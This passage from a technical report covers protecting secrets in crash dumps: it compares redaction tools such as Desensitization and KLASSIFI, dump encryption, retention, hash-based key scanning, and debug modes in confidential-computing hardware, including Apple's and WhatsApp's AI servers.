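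The researchers collected 13,390 crash reports from five programs, including Firefox and the PHP language interpreter. On average, the tool removed 80.9% of the non-zero bytes from core dumps and 49.0% from minidumps, although the paper's conclusion gives 86.6% and 40.9%. It removed almost all text strings of nine or more characters from the core dumps. Two crash-analysis services, including the one that Firefox's developers use, sorted the processed reports into the same groups as the originals. Processing generally took less than 15 seconds per crash.

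The study also shows that a minidump is a weak form of redaction. Firefox stores short text strings on the stack to save time, so a minidump can contain a website cookie shorter than 64 characters. When Ding and colleagues inserted bugs that crashed the browser at chosen points, they found cookies in some minidumps and form entries, including passwords and credit card details, in others, and their tool removed both.

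The researchers did not test encryption keys, but the method should work well on raw keys in a modern program. The tool treats a value as a pointer, and keeps it, if it is a valid address in the program's memory. If a program uses 8 GB of memory, a random 64-bit value has about a one in two billion chance of being a valid address, so the chance that the tool would keep any of the four such values in a 32-byte key is about one in 500 million. In an older 32-bit program that used 1 GB, each 32-bit part of the key would have a one in four chance of being kept. The modules that look for attacks might also misclassify part of a key as malicious code and keep it.

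Developers can still see where a program failed, but often not what data it was processing. Ding and colleagues suggest asking some volunteers to send complete dumps. This is reasonable for a browser with millions of users, but a company with one signing service has no volunteers.

The fourth approach is to search the finished dump for recognisable kinds of data. *Knowledge & Learning-based Adaptable System for Sensitive Information Identification and Handling* (Kaul, Kesarwani and colleagues, 2021) describes KLASSIFI, an IBM tool that combines word lists, text patterns and machine-learning classifiers to find items such as names, addresses and credit card numbers. It overwrites them without changing the structures that debuggers rely on. Users can correct its mistakes and add their own categories.

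KLASSIFI processed a 128 GB dump in 84 minutes, while customers told the researchers that existing tools took days. But the dumps in the speed tests were synthetic, and the researchers could not measure accuracy because they knew of no benchmark for such tools. When they ran a commercial tool on KLASSIFI's output from one system dump, it found nothing more to remove, though both tools might miss the same secrets. The built-in categories the researchers name are mostly personal data, so a company would probably need to add its own for keys.

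If KLASSIFI can't finish within the time the user allows, it erases whole groups of data without examining them, which makes the dump less useful rather than less safe. However, it can also produce a report listing all the sensitive data it found. The researchers say this report needs the same access controls as the original dump. It would probably be more useful to a thief than the dump, because the sensitive data has already been located.

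| System | What the engineer receives | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrash | A core dump without the marked data | Removed a password from an SSH client's dump | Misses copies made by binary libraries |
| Castro and colleagues | A new input that causes the same crash | Revealed 0.19% of the bits in a Word document | May not reproduce race conditions |
| Desensitization | Pointers, heap records and possible traces of attacks | Removed 80.9% of non-zero bytes from core dumps | Removes most of the data the program was using |
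| KLASSIFI | A dump without recognised sensitive data | Processed 128 GB in 84 minutes | Unmeasured accuracy |

None of these tests involved a server's signing key. Ding and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had not seen any redaction method proposed in earlier research used in practice. Microsoft redacts its own dumps but hasn't published the method or an error rate.

### Containing the file

Because redaction can fail, a company can also treat every dump as if it contained secrets. The helper that saves the dump can encrypt it with a public key before writing it to disk, while the matching private key stays in a protected analysis environment. Neither the crashed server nor a thief who copies a dump from a backup can then decrypt it. The protection ends when an engineer decrypts the dump and saves an unencrypted copy.

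The engineer therefore needs to examine the dump inside the production environment, and has to bring the debugger and symbol files there instead of taking the dump out as usual. This is less convenient because in an environment like Microsoft's, with no email or web browsing, an engineer can't look up an error message or send the file to an outside vendor. The company can make the work easier by letting engineers take out a stack trace after a second person has checked it.

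Microsoft now bans removing crash dump material from production. The earlier policy covered only keys, so an engineer could still move a dump that appeared to contain none. The ban is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing what is in the file. But Microsoft does not explain in its addendum whether a technical barrier enforces the ban, and a rule alone is easy to break during an outage.

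Scheduled deletion limits how many dumps a thief can find. In the earlier example, a company collects 100,000 dumps a year, about ten of them with a high-value key. If it keeps each dump for 90 days, it has about 25,000 at any time, containing an average of 2.5 such keys, compared with about 1,900 dumps and 0.2 keys if it deletes them after seven days. A short retention period can make rare faults harder to diagnose, because an engineer may need to compare crashes that happened months apart.

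Deletion can also destroy evidence, as it may have done in the Storm-0558 case. A company can avoid this by keeping a small record after it deletes the dump. The record would include the time of the crash, the identifiers of the keys the program was using, every transfer of the dump and everyone who opened it. It would contain no secrets and take up little space, so the company could keep it for years after the keys stopped being valid.

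### Scanning as a last check

Credential scanning comes last because it can only find secrets that the earlier controls missed, and because keys in memory often lack the patterns that scanners look for. A company can improve its chances of finding them by searching for its own keys, but a scanner with a list of every signing key would itself be a valuable target for attackers.

One solution is to give the scanner a cryptographic hash of each key, a short value from which nobody can feasibly recover a random key. The scanner hashes each 32-byte stretch of the dump and compares the results. If programs store keys only at addresses divisible by eight, an 8 GB dump has about a billion possible locations, which a server could check in minutes. The method gives almost no false alarms, but it would miss a key in a different format or with some bytes missing, because the hash would be different.

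The company should also test the scanner regularly by putting harmless test keys into the memory of real services and then crashing those services. Microsoft might have found some of the limitations of its own scanning sooner with regular tests.

### Confidential computing and its debug modes

Confidential computing hardware has debug modes that let someone outside read the protected memory, so that developers can debug their programs while writing them. A production system has to run with these modes off, and its users need a way to check that they are off.

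Attestation can provide this check because the hardware signs a statement that covers its debug settings. The table shows how the main technologies handle debugging.

| Technology | What it protects | Debug mode | What attestation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of a program, called an enclave | A setting fixed when the enclave starts | The setting |
| Intel TDX | A whole VM | A setting fixed when the VM starts | The setting |
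| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole VM | A policy that lets the host ask the processor's firmware to decrypt memory | The policy |
| NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | The GPU's memory and its data transfers | A developer mode with the protections off | The GPU's debug status |

Before releasing a model's data key, a key service can check that debugging is off on both the processor and the GPU. It must check this explicitly, because a system in debug mode can still produce a validly signed attestation. A service that verifies only the signature could release the key to a machine whose operator can read its memory.

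A VM that saves unencrypted dumps of itself would still pass this check, because the hardware would correctly report that debugging is off. Someone has to examine the VM's software to find the problem.

Switching off the debug modes leaves developers with little information when a program fails in production. *Crash dumps and/or stack traces*, a discussion among developers of Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs inside SGX enclaves, concerns a customer who was running a C++ program in production. The customer wanted core dumps because its staff knew how to find faults with them. Gramine did not support core dumps, and it was unclear what a secure one would be. SGX treats the machine's operator as a possible attacker, but the operator would normally collect the dump and might also be able to crash the program deliberately to obtain one.

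One proposal was to encrypt the dump so that only enclaves signed by the same developer could read it. Participants worried that this might not work after a crash, because the fault could have damaged the memory that the encryption code uses. The program might then fail to write the dump or write it insecurely. In the worst case, an attacker who had caused the damage might be able to choose the encryption key.

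The customer also suggested logging only a stack trace, which would reveal much less. But a crash can interrupt a program at any point, and it was unclear whether the available stack-trace libraries could run safely then. One developer recommended reproducing the fault on a test system and attaching a debugger there, but acknowledged that this takes much more effort than reading production logs. It also may not work for a fault that appears only under production traffic.

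Two large AI services decide in advance what information can leave their servers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for Apple's devices, has no remote login or general debugging tools, even for staff handling an outage. Only logs and measurements that Apple has defined beforehand can leave a server. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features on users' messages in confidential VMs, filters its logs so that only approved lines, such as error messages, can leave. Neither set of rules would allow a full memory dump to leave. If the approved logs don't explain a fault, engineers have to add a new measurement, release a new version and wait for the fault to happen again.
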